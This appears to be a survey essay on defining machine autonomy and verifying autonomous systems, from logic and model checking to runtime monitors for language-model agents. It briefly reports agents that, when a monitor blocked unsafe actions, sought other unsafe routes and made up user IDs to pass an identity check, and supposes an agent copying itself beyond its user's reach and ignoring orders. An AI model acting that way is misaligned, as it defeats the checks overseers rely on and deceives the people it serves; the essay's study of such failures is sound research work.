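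*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines an agent as autonomous only when nobody holds a mandate over it, so none of these running times matters under its definition. A mandate is a record that a person creates, and can revoke, of what the agent may do on their behalf. An agent with a mandate is "delegated", however rarely anyone uses the power to revoke the mandate.

This definition reverses how many machines are usually classified. Suppose the delivery robot runs for a year without a message from the staff, who could change or cancel its task at any moment. Kugele and colleagues would class it as fully autonomous, but under this definition it isn't autonomous at all. The same goes for a self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip, and for a coding agent that completes a task for a developer. But an agent that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

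The definition excludes the random walker by first requiring the system to be an agent in a demanding sense. The system must have standing intentions, perceive its situation, judge what matters in it, choose within constraints and revise its behaviour after feedback. The walker does none of this, so it isn't autonomous even though it has no mandate.

A company can own an agent, or be able to switch it off, without holding a mandate over it. For example, a company might run an agent on its own computers on behalf of a customer. The customer holds the mandate and can end the agent's authority to act, while the company can cut the power. If the customer revokes the mandate and the company leaves the agent running, the agent becomes autonomous, even though the company could still stop it immediately.

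This result is odd for anyone worried about losing control of machines. Suppose a second agent has copied itself to computers its user cannot reach and ignores the user's orders, but the user has not revoked its mandate. Under the definition, this agent is still delegated, while the first agent, which anybody at the company could unplug, is autonomous. The definition is good for identifying who should answer for an agent's behaviour, but whether anyone can stop the agent has to be established separately.

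### The case against levels

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that a single scale of autonomy confuses at least two properties: self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can look after itself and its task, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. An expert coding agent that must get approval for every edit is highly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness. A reckless agent that deletes databases without asking is the reverse. Rating both as moderately autonomous would hide that the first could probably work under fewer restrictions and the second needs more.

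The US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, had rejected levels of autonomy a year earlier in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It found that they direct attention to the computer when designers should focus on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, whereas a drone might cruise by itself and hand control to a pilot when it finds something unexpected. The board added that machines, like soldiers, are never fully autonomous.

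More recent scales answer part of this criticism. Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role, so it classifies the relationship between person and machine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy separately from three other properties, including the effect an agent can have on its surroundings and the complexity of its goals. *Molecular LLM Agents* recommends reporting a continuous measure of human involvement alongside the level. Defenders of levels can also argue that regulators need categories, because a rule has to specify which machines require constant monitoring and which need only occasional review.

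These replies justify using levels for a stated function under stated conditions. People can check and enforce a claim such as "This agent releases code only after a programmer approves it, when working on the shop's website." The replies don't justify giving an entire agent one number, which the ranges in the AI Agent Index suggest would often be misleading. A careful certificate would have to specify from whom the agent is autonomous, for what and in which context, as Carabelea, Boissier and Florea proposed.

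### Autonomy in law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system in part as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". An introductory note explains this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Act sets no minimum degree, and even a thermostat has some independence. The definition excludes simple devices mainly by also requiring that the system infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, so a program that only carries out rules written by people doesn't qualify.

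The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is much more specific. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Under this definition, a missile that steers itself towards a target chosen by a person is not autonomous, however sophisticated its steering.

The directive expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The definition in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* would exclude such a weapon as long as a commander held a revocable mandate over it. A treaty banning "autonomous weapons" would therefore prohibit the weapon under the directive's definition but not under the paper's.

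## What a verifier would have to check under each definition

Verifying computer security poses a similar problem, because different organisations mean different things by "secure". Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, recommend four stages: find out what a community needs, express it as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. They point out that only the last stage is purely mathematical. Some definitions of autonomy fail at the second stage, because they don't determine what would count as meeting them. Others give a definite requirement that a verifier cannot check by watching the machine, or cannot check at all.

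### Wordings that name no property

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of runs, so every possible run is either in the set or outside it. Definitions of autonomy that depend on words such as "own" or "impose" often don't settle which runs, or which machines, qualify.

Suppose a clerk asks the delivery robot to collect the post. The robot's battery is full and it has nothing else to do, so collecting the post scores highest by its table of drives, and it goes. One verifier reports that the robot pursued its own goal, because it would have refused if its battery had been low. Another reports that the staff imposed the goal, because their engineer wrote the table that made the robot accept. The verifiers agree about every message, movement and line of code, so no further test could show which is right.

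Verifiers could agree to count a goal as imposed only when the staff write it directly into the robot's current goals, which anyone can check by reading the program. But the robot with the overwhelming obedience drive would then count as pursuing only its own goals. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, quotes Bertrand Russell's complaint that whatever is precise is remote from what we normally think. Verifiers who adopt a precise rule will agree with each other, but they may be checking something other than autonomy.

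### What a log can refute

Alpern and Schneider distinguish two kinds of precise property by what a finite record can show.

- A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates the property, it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can put it right. Formally, every run outside the property has a finite beginning that no run inside the property shares.
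- A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run inside the property.

"The robot never blocks a fire exit" is a safety property, and a log that shows the robot parked in front of one refutes it. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel" is a liveness property, which no log can refute because the robot might still deliver the parcel after the log ends.

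The four levels that Kugele and colleagues define by when the user sends input include both kinds:

| Level | Requirement | Kind | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, non-autonomous | Input at every step | Safety | One step without input |
| A1, intermittent | Input and silence both keep recurring for ever | Liveness | No finite log |
| A2, eventual | Input stops for good at some point | Liveness | No finite log |
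| A3, full | No input at any step | Safety | One message |

No system can be at both A1 and A2, since input cannot both recur forever and stop for good. But if a user has sent the robot one message every Monday for a year, the log is consistent with either level, and a longer log would not settle which one applies. A log can refute A0 or A3 but cannot confirm them, because a user who has never sent a message may send one tomorrow.

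Engineers can often use a model to prove a property that no log could establish. For a safety property, they look for an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For a liveness property, they look for a quantity that falls with every step but cannot fall for ever. If the robot starts 60 metres from the post room and every step takes it at least a metre closer, it arrives within 60 steps. This method doesn't help with A2, which concerns the user's behaviour, because no proof about the robot can show that a clerk will stop pressing buttons. Adding a deadline to A2 is more useful, because a one-year log can then show whether the user sent anything between day 31 and day 365.

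Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The robot delivers the parcel, and nobody intervenes before it does" is a typical combination. One intervention before delivery would refute it, but a long delay would not.

### Comparing runs

A single run cannot show whether a machine is independent of its environment. If the environment supplies 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and a machine produces the same bits, the machine may be copying them, or it may be tossing a coin and have matched them by chance. The verifier needs to know what the machine would have done if the environment had supplied different bits.

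Goguen and Meseguer made this kind of comparison precise to protect secrets. Under their definition of noninterference, one group of users does not interfere with another if removing all the first group's commands from any sequence of commands would not change the output the second group sees afterward.

Here the environment corresponds to the first group and an observer of the machine's bits to the second. Our machines need an input at every step, so we can set all the environment's bits to 0 instead of deleting them. Each machine again starts at 0.

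| Machine | Output when the environment supplies 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | Output when it supplies 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Clock | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Mixer | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

One pair of runs is enough to show that the copier and the mixer depend on the environment. The clock behaves the same in both runs, but to show that it never depends on the environment, the verifier would have to rule out a difference for every other sequence too.

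*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave requirements of this kind their name. A property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so a hyperproperty applies to a whole system rather than to individual runs. Another example in the paper is a one-second limit on the average response time over all runs, where whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. The information measures of autonomy are also averages over many runs, so they too describe a whole system.

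The coin needs a different test, because two of its runs will usually differ even if the environment supplies the same bits. Generalised noninterference allows for chance. It requires that for any two possible runs, there is a third that combines the environment's bits from one with the machine's bits from the other. The coin passes, since every combination of bits is possible. But no finite set of observations could show that a machine fails, because the missing run might still occur.

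This test is also too easy to pass. Suppose a machine copies the environment's bit 99% of the time and outputs the opposite bit the rest of the time. Every combination of bits is still possible, so the machine passes, although the environment almost completely controls it. To detect this, a verifier has to compare how often each combination occurs over many runs, which can give strong evidence but not proof.

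A verifier who has a model of the machine can do better. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes self-composition, in which the verifier puts two copies of the system side by side, gives them different inputs and uses an ordinary model checker to see whether their outputs ever differ. Two copies of the clock that start at the same bit always match, so the clock is independent of its environment. For finite systems, a model checker can also handle requirements such as generalised noninterference, but each switch from "for every run" to "there is a run" exponentially increases the computation needed.

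The verifier also has to check independence on the finished machine, because a machine can lack it even when its design has it. Suppose a design allows the next bit to be either 0 or 1, whatever the environment supplies. The coin and the copier both implement this design, because neither does anything it forbids. Any ordinary property that holds for every run of the design also holds for the copier, but independence does not. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, in which a program may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs don't depend on the secret until a programmer implements the design by always printing the secret bit.

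### Branches not taken

Free choice depends on runs that never happened. To show that the robot could have taken the ramp when it took the lift, a verifier needs another possible run with the same history up to the choice, in which the robot takes the ramp. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a requirement of the same form, that at least one run from each starting state must terminate.

One trip by ramp from the same state would confirm that the robot could have taken the ramp. A thousand trips by lift would not refute that claim, since the robot might take the ramp next time. By contrast, one run can refute a safety property, but no number of runs can confirm it.

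Engineers can try this with software by saving the robot's memory and sensor readings at the lift door, restoring them and letting the robot choose again. A deterministic program will take the lift every time. If the robot has a one in ten chance of taking the ramp, it has about an 88% chance of taking it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

The result depends on how much the engineers restore. If they restore only the robot's position and its parcel, a deterministic robot may sometimes take the ramp because other parts of its memory differ. List would accept this as evidence of a real alternative, but Birch would not. More attempts would not settle their disagreement, and neither would the logic of "seeing to it that", because it takes the branches as given. The coin would also pass this test quickly, so a trip by ramp shows that the option was open but not that the choice was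 up to the robot.

### Questions with no general method

A certification body might want a program that reads any robot's code and determines whether the robot's actions depend on its sensors. No such program can exist, for the following reason. Take any program p and any input x, and write a robot program that does two things:

1. It runs p on x and ignores the result.
2. If p ever finishes, it copies its sensor reading to its motors.

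If p finishes, the robot's actions depend on its sensors. If p runs forever, the robot never acts, so its actions depend on nothing. A certification program that gave the right answer for every robot would therefore solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem (1953) generalises this argument. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it but others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of determining whether a program adds 1 to any number it receives, which sounds easy.

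Fox stresses two limits of Rice's theorem. It rules out a method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. Anyone can see, for example, that the clock ignores its input. The theorem also covers only what a program computes, not how. It is easy to check, for instance, whether a machine has exactly ten states. If a definition of autonomy requires an explicit table of motivations in the code, the theorem doesn't prevent a verifier from checking for one. But the robot with three fixed rules would then not count as autonomous, although it behaves exactly like the one with two drives.

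A related result affects unpredictability. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). A million bits from a pseudo-random generator have low complexity, because a short program containing the generator and its seed can output them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than 1 in 500 strings of any given length have a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Unlike entropy, complexity therefore distinguishes the coin from the generator regardless of who knows the seed.

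No program can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. Adding perhaps a thousand bits of instructions would make it go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is over a million bits. The resulting program of about 11,000 bits would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

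A verifier can show that a machine's output has a simple pattern by finding a short program that produces it, but a verifier who finds none may not have searched long enough. Complexity, measured as the length of the shortest such program, also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large enough to make the measure meaningless for a short record.

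### Finite machines

A verifier can still check the four small machines, which have two states each. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same point to AI systems. If a neural network takes an input of L bits and always finishes, a verifier can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. An agent that calls the network in a loop may never finish, but its designers can guarantee that it does by limiting the number of steps.

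For machines with finite memory, the obstacle is practical. A robot with one megabit of memory, far less than a phone has, can be in 2^1,000,000 different states. Melo and colleagues suggest around 2^80 as the limit for a feasible search.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such a search covers only one fixed system. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, a standard language for mathematics. The theorem shows that no algorithm can list all the statements in that language that hold in every finite structure. A search might show that the delivery robot never gets stuck in one building with 50 rooms, but by the same kind of reasoning, no general method can show that a robot never gets stuck in any finite building, however large.

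Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite their own programs, and shows that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a certified property will still hold after the next rewrite. The paper concludes that a certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

That conclusion is too strong for a system that can change only in certain ways. Suppose the robot can rewrite its route planner however it likes, but a limiter on its motors keeps it below walking speed whatever the planner commands. A certificate for its top speed will remain valid however many new routes it learns. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts restrictions like this as a loss of generality, but the loss would matter little to a hospital. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards.

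### Where the goals came from

If autonomy means choosing one's own preferences or making one's own laws, a verifier has to check where a machine's goals came from, and its behaviour may not show this. For example, the two delivery robots both have a delivery drive of 0.6, but one learned it from complaints and an engineer set the other's. If the engineer now switches off all further learning, the two robots will act identically in every building.

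Reading the robots' code might reveal the difference, since only one contains a learning routine. But if the engineer copied that robot's entire memory into the other, the two would be identical bit for bit and only their histories would differ. A verifier would then need records of how each robot was developed, such as training logs and dated versions of the program. Rice's theorem doesn't apply here, because a program's history is not part of what it computes or how it computes it.

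Behaviour may not even reveal a machine's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique for inferring an agent's reward function, which scores each action in each situation, from what the agent does. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a basic difficulty for which Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and if every reward is zero, all behaviour is equally good. When the agent is perfectly rational, watching it in enough different environments removes the ambiguities that matter.

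Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is much worse when nobody knows how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour π:

p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner fits, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Each of the following explanations is consistent with everything the delivery robot does:

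| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To deliver parcels and keep its battery charged | Sensibly |
| Nothing | It follows fixed rules whatever the rewards are |
| To do exactly what it does at each moment | It always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing exactly what it does at each moment | It always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
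| To leave parcels undelivered and its battery flat | It does the opposite of what would be sensible |

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't rule out the silly ones. The three explanations in the middle of the table take hardly any more information to describe than the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest available. The last is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses both the rewards and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make an assumption about what counts as rational, which no amount of observation can supply.

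Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about people, and they argue for one part of it without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a person's behavior is more complex than the silly ones. Robots should be easier to check, because a verifier can often read the planner in the code. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention, as a promising first try, later work in which a program first assumes that an agent is roughly rational, then learns its systematic mistakes. But even a method that identified an agent's preferences perfectly would not show whether the agent had chosen them.

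### Measuring autonomy by watching

A verifier who has neither a system's code nor its history, such as someone who meets an unknown vehicle on the road or an unknown drone in a war, can only watch what it does. For these cases, Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes comparing the system's actions with a table of what people do in the same situation. The system's actions form one string and the human actions another, with one symbol per action. The score is the edit distance between the strings, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. A higher score means behaviour less like a person's and counts as more autonomy. Scores below 2 correspond to level 1, and scores from 5 to 5.9 correspond to level 5, the highest.

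Suppose the table records that people turn left, right, left, right. A robot that plans its own route and makes the same turns scores 0, which is level 1. If the random walker's coin sends it right, right, left, left, two turns differ from the table, so the walker scores 2 and reaches level 2. A robot that a clerk steers through the walker's turns by remote control also reaches level 2. Pittman treats the result as a minimum level, so level 1 is not strictly wrong for the robot that plans its own route, but level 2 is wrong for the walker and the clerk's robot.

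The scale also has a problem with longer records. Ten left turns followed by ten right turns have an edit distance of 20 from the same turns in reverse order, far above the maximum of 5.9, so the score would need adjusting for length. Pittman acknowledges that the measure applies only to actions with a recorded human equivalent. This excludes actions that no person would take, which should count most if autonomy means being unlike a person. The measure might help detect that no ordinary human driver is at the controls, but a machine can be unlike a human driver without governing itself.

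### No fixed specification

It is also harder to verify that an agent behaves as it should when the agent can set its own goals. If the specification is that a delivery robot achieves the goals on its list, and the robot can rewrite the list, a verifier who starts by checking deliveries may later find that the robot's goal has changed to watering plants.

The verifier could instead check that the robot achieves whatever goals it sets itself. But the robot could always pass this check by adopting, at each moment, the goal of doing what it was about to do anyway, as in the third row of the table of explanations. Passing the check would therefore not help anyone predict what the robot will do.

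People can also set limits that apply whatever the robot's goals are, such as a maximum speed. If the limit is just another goal, a robot that can revise all its goals can remove it. The verifier can guarantee the limit only if the robot cannot change it, and then the robot is not free to revise everything. The verifier therefore cannot guarantee anything that depends on the robot's goals if the robot is completely free to change them.

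### The definitions compared

The table applies each definition to the four small machines. For unpredictability, the observer knows each machine's rule and sees the environment's bits. If those bits were hidden, the copier and the mixer would also be unpredictable. Bertschinger and colleagues require self-determination in addition to independence, and their two measures give different results for the mixer.

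The table's entries for human control assume that no person supplies the environment's bits. If a clerk supplied one at every step, the formulas of Kugele and colleagues would classify all four machines as non-autonomous, including the coin and the clock, whose behavior does not depend on the clerk's bits.

| Definition | Coin | Clock | Copier | Mixer | Kind of property | Evidence that would settle it |
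|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Yes | No | No | No | A relation between a machine and an observer | A successful method of prediction refutes it; nothing confirms it in general without knowledge of the mechanism |
| Independence from the environment | Yes | Yes | No | No | A hyperproperty, which compares runs | A model of the finished machine; for deterministic machines, one pair of runs can refute it |
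| Independence with self-determination | No | Yes | No | Depends on the measure | A statistical property of many runs | The machine's wiring, or experiments that set its states, once people agree which variables belong to it |
| Choosing one's own preferences | No | No | No | No | A fact about origin | The code and a record of its development, once people agree what counts as the machine's own choice; no evidence could show that a machine chose all its preferences |
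| Making one's own laws | No | No | No | No | A fact about origin and organisation | For Kant's version, the principles the machine acts on and why it accepts them; for the biological version, experiments that stop one process to see whether the others run down |
| Free choice | Only if chance counts as choice | No | No | No | A claim about branches not taken | Repeated choices from the same restored state, once people agree on the level of description; these show open options but not whose choice it was |
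| Acting without human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety or liveness, depending on the level | A log can refute A0 or A3; A1 and A2 need a deadline before a log can settle them |

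## Verifying a system without first defining autonomy

An office that wants to use a delivery robot cannot wait for everyone to agree on one of these definitions. Engineers can instead list the decisions the robot will make without a person, and verify those. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) sets out a method for doing this. It describes autonomous systems only loosely, as systems that decide for themselves what to do and when, and the method doesn't depend on that description.

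### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

The method applies to machines with a separate decision-maker. In many robots, aircraft and satellites, one program makes the high-level choices, such as where to go, and a control system handles steering and speed. Fisher and colleagues write the decision-maker as a BDI agent and check it exhaustively. They leave the control system to mathematical analysis and simulation, and the hardware to physical tests.

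An exhaustive check is feasible because the agent's choices are simpler than the physical world. A control system deals with continuously varying quantities such as speed, while the agent mostly receives yes-or-no messages such as "the battery is low". The delivery robot's agent might have a rule to drive into the lift if the goal is to take a parcel upstairs and the robot believes the lift is there.

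The verification has four steps:

1. The engineers write the agent and list every message that can reach it from outside.
2. They run a model checker on the agent's program. Whenever the agent asks for information, the checker tries every combination of messages on the list, so it assumes nothing about how the world behaves.
3. They can then add explicit assumptions about the rest of the system, such as "the motors carry out every command", and prove further conclusions from them.
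4. If they change the agent, they repeat the check. If they only learn more about its surroundings, they revise the assumptions.

The properties they check concern the agent's beliefs and intentions. One example is

B(φ → ◇bad) → □¬I(φ).

B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends", ◇ means "at some future moment", and □ means "at all future moments". If the agent believes that φ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends φ.

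This lets engineers distinguish deliberate danger from accidental danger. The danger is accidental if the robot drives into an empty lift shaft because a dirty sensor made it believe a lift was there, and deliberate if it drives in believing that the shaft is empty, which means its decision program is faulty. Fisher and colleagues point out that we judge people similarly, regarding someone as acting safely if they competently choose the safest option given what they know. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas engineers can check an agent's choices in detail.

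The formula's weakness is that an ignorant agent easily satisfies it. A robot that cannot form beliefs about lift shafts never believes that one is dangerous, so it passes. A better rule requires a positive belief, allowing the robot to drive into the lift only when it believes the lift is there. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) proved a property of this stronger kind for a car's cruise control. Their agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

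### A satellite with a broken thruster

Dennis and colleagues also applied the method to satellites flying in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle many faults on its own. It has thrusters in three directions, with two fuel lines each, and if one line breaks, the agent can switch to the other.

The team had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted faults, and on physical test vehicles. They then ran the model checker on the decision-making agent alone. One property they checked was that, if planning succeeds, the agent will eventually believe it is holding its position, unless it believes a thruster is broken.

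| What can fail | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent eventually believes that it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Thrusters in any of the three directions | The agent eventually believes this, or believes that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |
| Thrusters in one direction, if switching fuel lines always repairs them | The agent eventually believes that it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |

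All three properties held under the stated assumptions about planning and carrying out plans. The team could not check the last property with failures in all three directions because the problem became too large.

The model checker also found errors that testing had missed. For example, the agent needed extra rules for when it had abandoned a manoeuvre and then learned that another thruster had broken, and for when a repaired thruster broke again. Fisher and colleagues report another error, in which an order arriving at the wrong moment could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

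The work of checking grows quickly with the number of messages. Ten independent yes-or-no messages have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have over a million, which the checker may have to try again after every action. Dennis and colleagues therefore limited the messages in most of their checks. They also assumed that messages change only when the agent acts, so the checks could miss errors that occur when information changes while the agent is reasoning.

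### False beliefs and the physical world

These properties concern a satellite's beliefs, so it could satisfy them all while drifting out of formation. To conclude anything about its actual orbit, engineers also need to show that its plans work and that its sensors report its position correctly. The method does not provide this evidence, but engineers can use it to identify exactly what is missing.

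Dennis and colleagues proved that a rescue robot searching a grid of nine squares will find a survivor if its sensors and motors work and the survivor stays still. The proof fails without the last condition because the robot and the survivor could keep missing each other.

Engineers can sometimes prove the physical part too. Researchers first proved that cars will not collide if they keep a distance calculated from their speeds, braking power and reaction times. Dennis and colleagues later showed that their cruise control agent's additional goals, such as driving at the speed limit, never make it accelerate when it believes it is too close. Together, the two results rule out a collision only if the car measures and calculates the distance correctly.

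The assumption that a sensor is always correct is never quite true. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove probabilistic statements instead, such as how often an agent avoids bad states if its sensors are right 98% of the time, but left this for future work. Fisher and colleagues also left out agents that learn or invent new plans.

### Deriving rules from human licences

A model checker can only check rules that somebody has written. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* suggests deriving them from the way authorities license people to do the same job. It first divides a system's control into three layers:

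- The reactions layer makes fast adjustments, such as keeping a car in its lane.
- The rules layer follows explicit regulations, such as stopping at a red light.
- The principles layer handles situations that the rules don't cover, or in which it may be right to break one, such as driving on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

Control theory and testing suit the reactions layer, and model checking suits the rules layer. The principles layer is the hardest to verify because it is often unclear what the system should do. Researchers have model-checked an aircraft agent that uses a simple ethical ranking of possible outcomes, but someone still has to choose the ranking.

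To find a system's requirements, engineers ask what a human worker's licence tests, what abilities it takes for granted, which laws apply and when the worker may break them, and what the equipment's designers assumed about its operator. They cannot reuse the human tests unchanged. A written exam is a reasonable test of a pilot's knowledge, but a program can store every regulation without being able to apply any of them, so examiners should test the program in realistic situations.

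The abilities that a licence assumes are easy to overlook. No regulation requires pilots to check continually that their aircraft still has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off, but software would need a way to detect it. Similarly, a human courier who smelled smoke would probably tell somebody, although the job description doesn't mention it.

Regulators also have to specify how much work a system must do. Otherwise, an air traffic control program could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, and the delivery robot could avoid hitting anybody by never leaving its charger.

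### Decisions that nobody can yet specify

Leahy and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to specify and verify the full range of decisions an autonomous system may need to make. A satellite that chooses between a few positions is a relatively easy case. A healthcare robot may have to decide whether a patient needs treatment, how to explain this, how strongly to encourage them, and whether to ask someone else to help. Each decision needs a different kind of rule, and verifying one provides little evidence about the others.

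Some decisions arise only after something has gone wrong. A monitoring program can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but somebody still has to specify whether the car should brake earlier, stop or drive only in safer conditions. The car may also fail to detect that its model of the world is out of date.

Leahy and colleagues also regard verifying opaque AI components as an unsolved problem. These components can be huge and may change over time, and any assumption about the data they will receive is likely to be wrong. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions and confining learned components to narrower jobs such as recognising objects. The rest of the system should then stop their errors from spreading.

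*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a design like this for a rover that inspects drums in a nuclear waste store. A BDI agent would choose where the rover goes. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain point, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and answer that the point is too close to a drum. This makes the agent's choices easy to examine, but if a learned component failed to recognise a drum, the agent would still act on a false belief.

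### Language-model agents

In most recent AI agents, a learned component, the language model, makes the high-level decisions, which is the opposite of what Luckcuck recommends. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) accepts that language models lack beliefs and desires in the human sense, but finds the BDI framework useful for organising such agents. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) suggests letting the model propose beliefs and plans, while explicit rules in the surrounding program determine which ones the agent adopts.

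Engineers can apply much of the BDI method to the program surrounding a language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes AgentVerify, a system that treats the language model as a component that might produce any output. Fisher and colleagues treat the outside world the same way. A model checker can prove, for example, that a program releases code only after a person approves it, whatever the language model proposes.

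The check cannot show that the model chooses well. It also cannot show that the model never chooses something it believes to be dangerous, because a language model, unlike a BDI agent, has no explicit list of beliefs for the checker to read. Writing the beliefs down in ordinary English doesn't fully solve this. In some designs that *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes, another learned model judges whether the written beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions, and that model can be wrong too.

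Checks of the surrounding program can still find serious faults. Dantas and colleagues report that 55% of 18 agent workflows failed a rule about human approval when checked with a tool called AgentProof. The tool can check workflows with up to 5,000 steps in less than a second, but only if the designers have fixed the workflow in advance. None of the studies in the review demonstrated model checking on realistic tasks that may take hundreds of actions.

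When engineers cannot check a whole system beforehand, they can monitor it while it runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions, such as requiring a customer-service agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening their account. Agent-C translates these rules into logic and prevents the model from generating an action that breaks them. Dantas and colleagues report that it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also completed more of its tasks, because Agent-C makes the model generate a permitted action instead of only blocking a forbidden one.

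Blocking unsafe actions can work badly on its own. In another study in the review, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents looked for other unsafe ways to proceed, and some made up user IDs to get past an identity check. A verifier therefore has to check whole tasks as well as single actions.

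These methods also depend on correct rules. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated English descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Dantas and colleagues report that 96.1% of its translations were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning, compared with 34.2% for a specially trained model. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may do better. But a valid rule with the wrong meaning is especially dangerous, because a proof that the agent obeys it may be mistaken for proof that the agent is safe.

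Other researchers check models directly against written policies. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, collected 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including AI companies' specifications for their own models, financial regulations and AI laws. A panel of language models classified only 489 of them as obligations that an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response or action. Many of the others apply to companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI.

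Rhodes and Singer gave models four prompts for each tested obligation and used another language model to judge the responses. GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the strict rules in OpenAI's specification at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the strict rules in Anthropic's, and a Claude Sonnet model broke 9.1%. The two documents are not equally hard to follow, though. On OpenAI's strict rules, the two Claude models failed about 19% of the prompts and GPT-4o failed about 36%. GPT-4o is also sixteen months older than the tested version of the specification.

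*SpecEval* (2025) had each company's model judge its own responses against the company's own specification. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google. Changing the judge moved a model's overall score by up to 0.22 but hardly changed the ranking. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but a regulator who required a minimum score of 0.8 would also have to specify the judge.

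### From "autonomous" to a checkable requirement

Suppose an office's purchase contract says "The delivery robot shall be autonomous." The supplier and the office could argue about this sentence indefinitely. The table replaces it with requirements they can check.

| Part | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Carry a parcel of up to 5 kg from the post room to a named office within 20 minutes | Time the trips |
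| Operating context | One four-storey building, on weekdays from 7:00 to 19:00, with dry floors and working lifts | Confirm that the test trips cover the whole range of these conditions |
| Permitted human inputs | Choosing a destination, loading the parcel and unloading it | Record everything people do to the robot |
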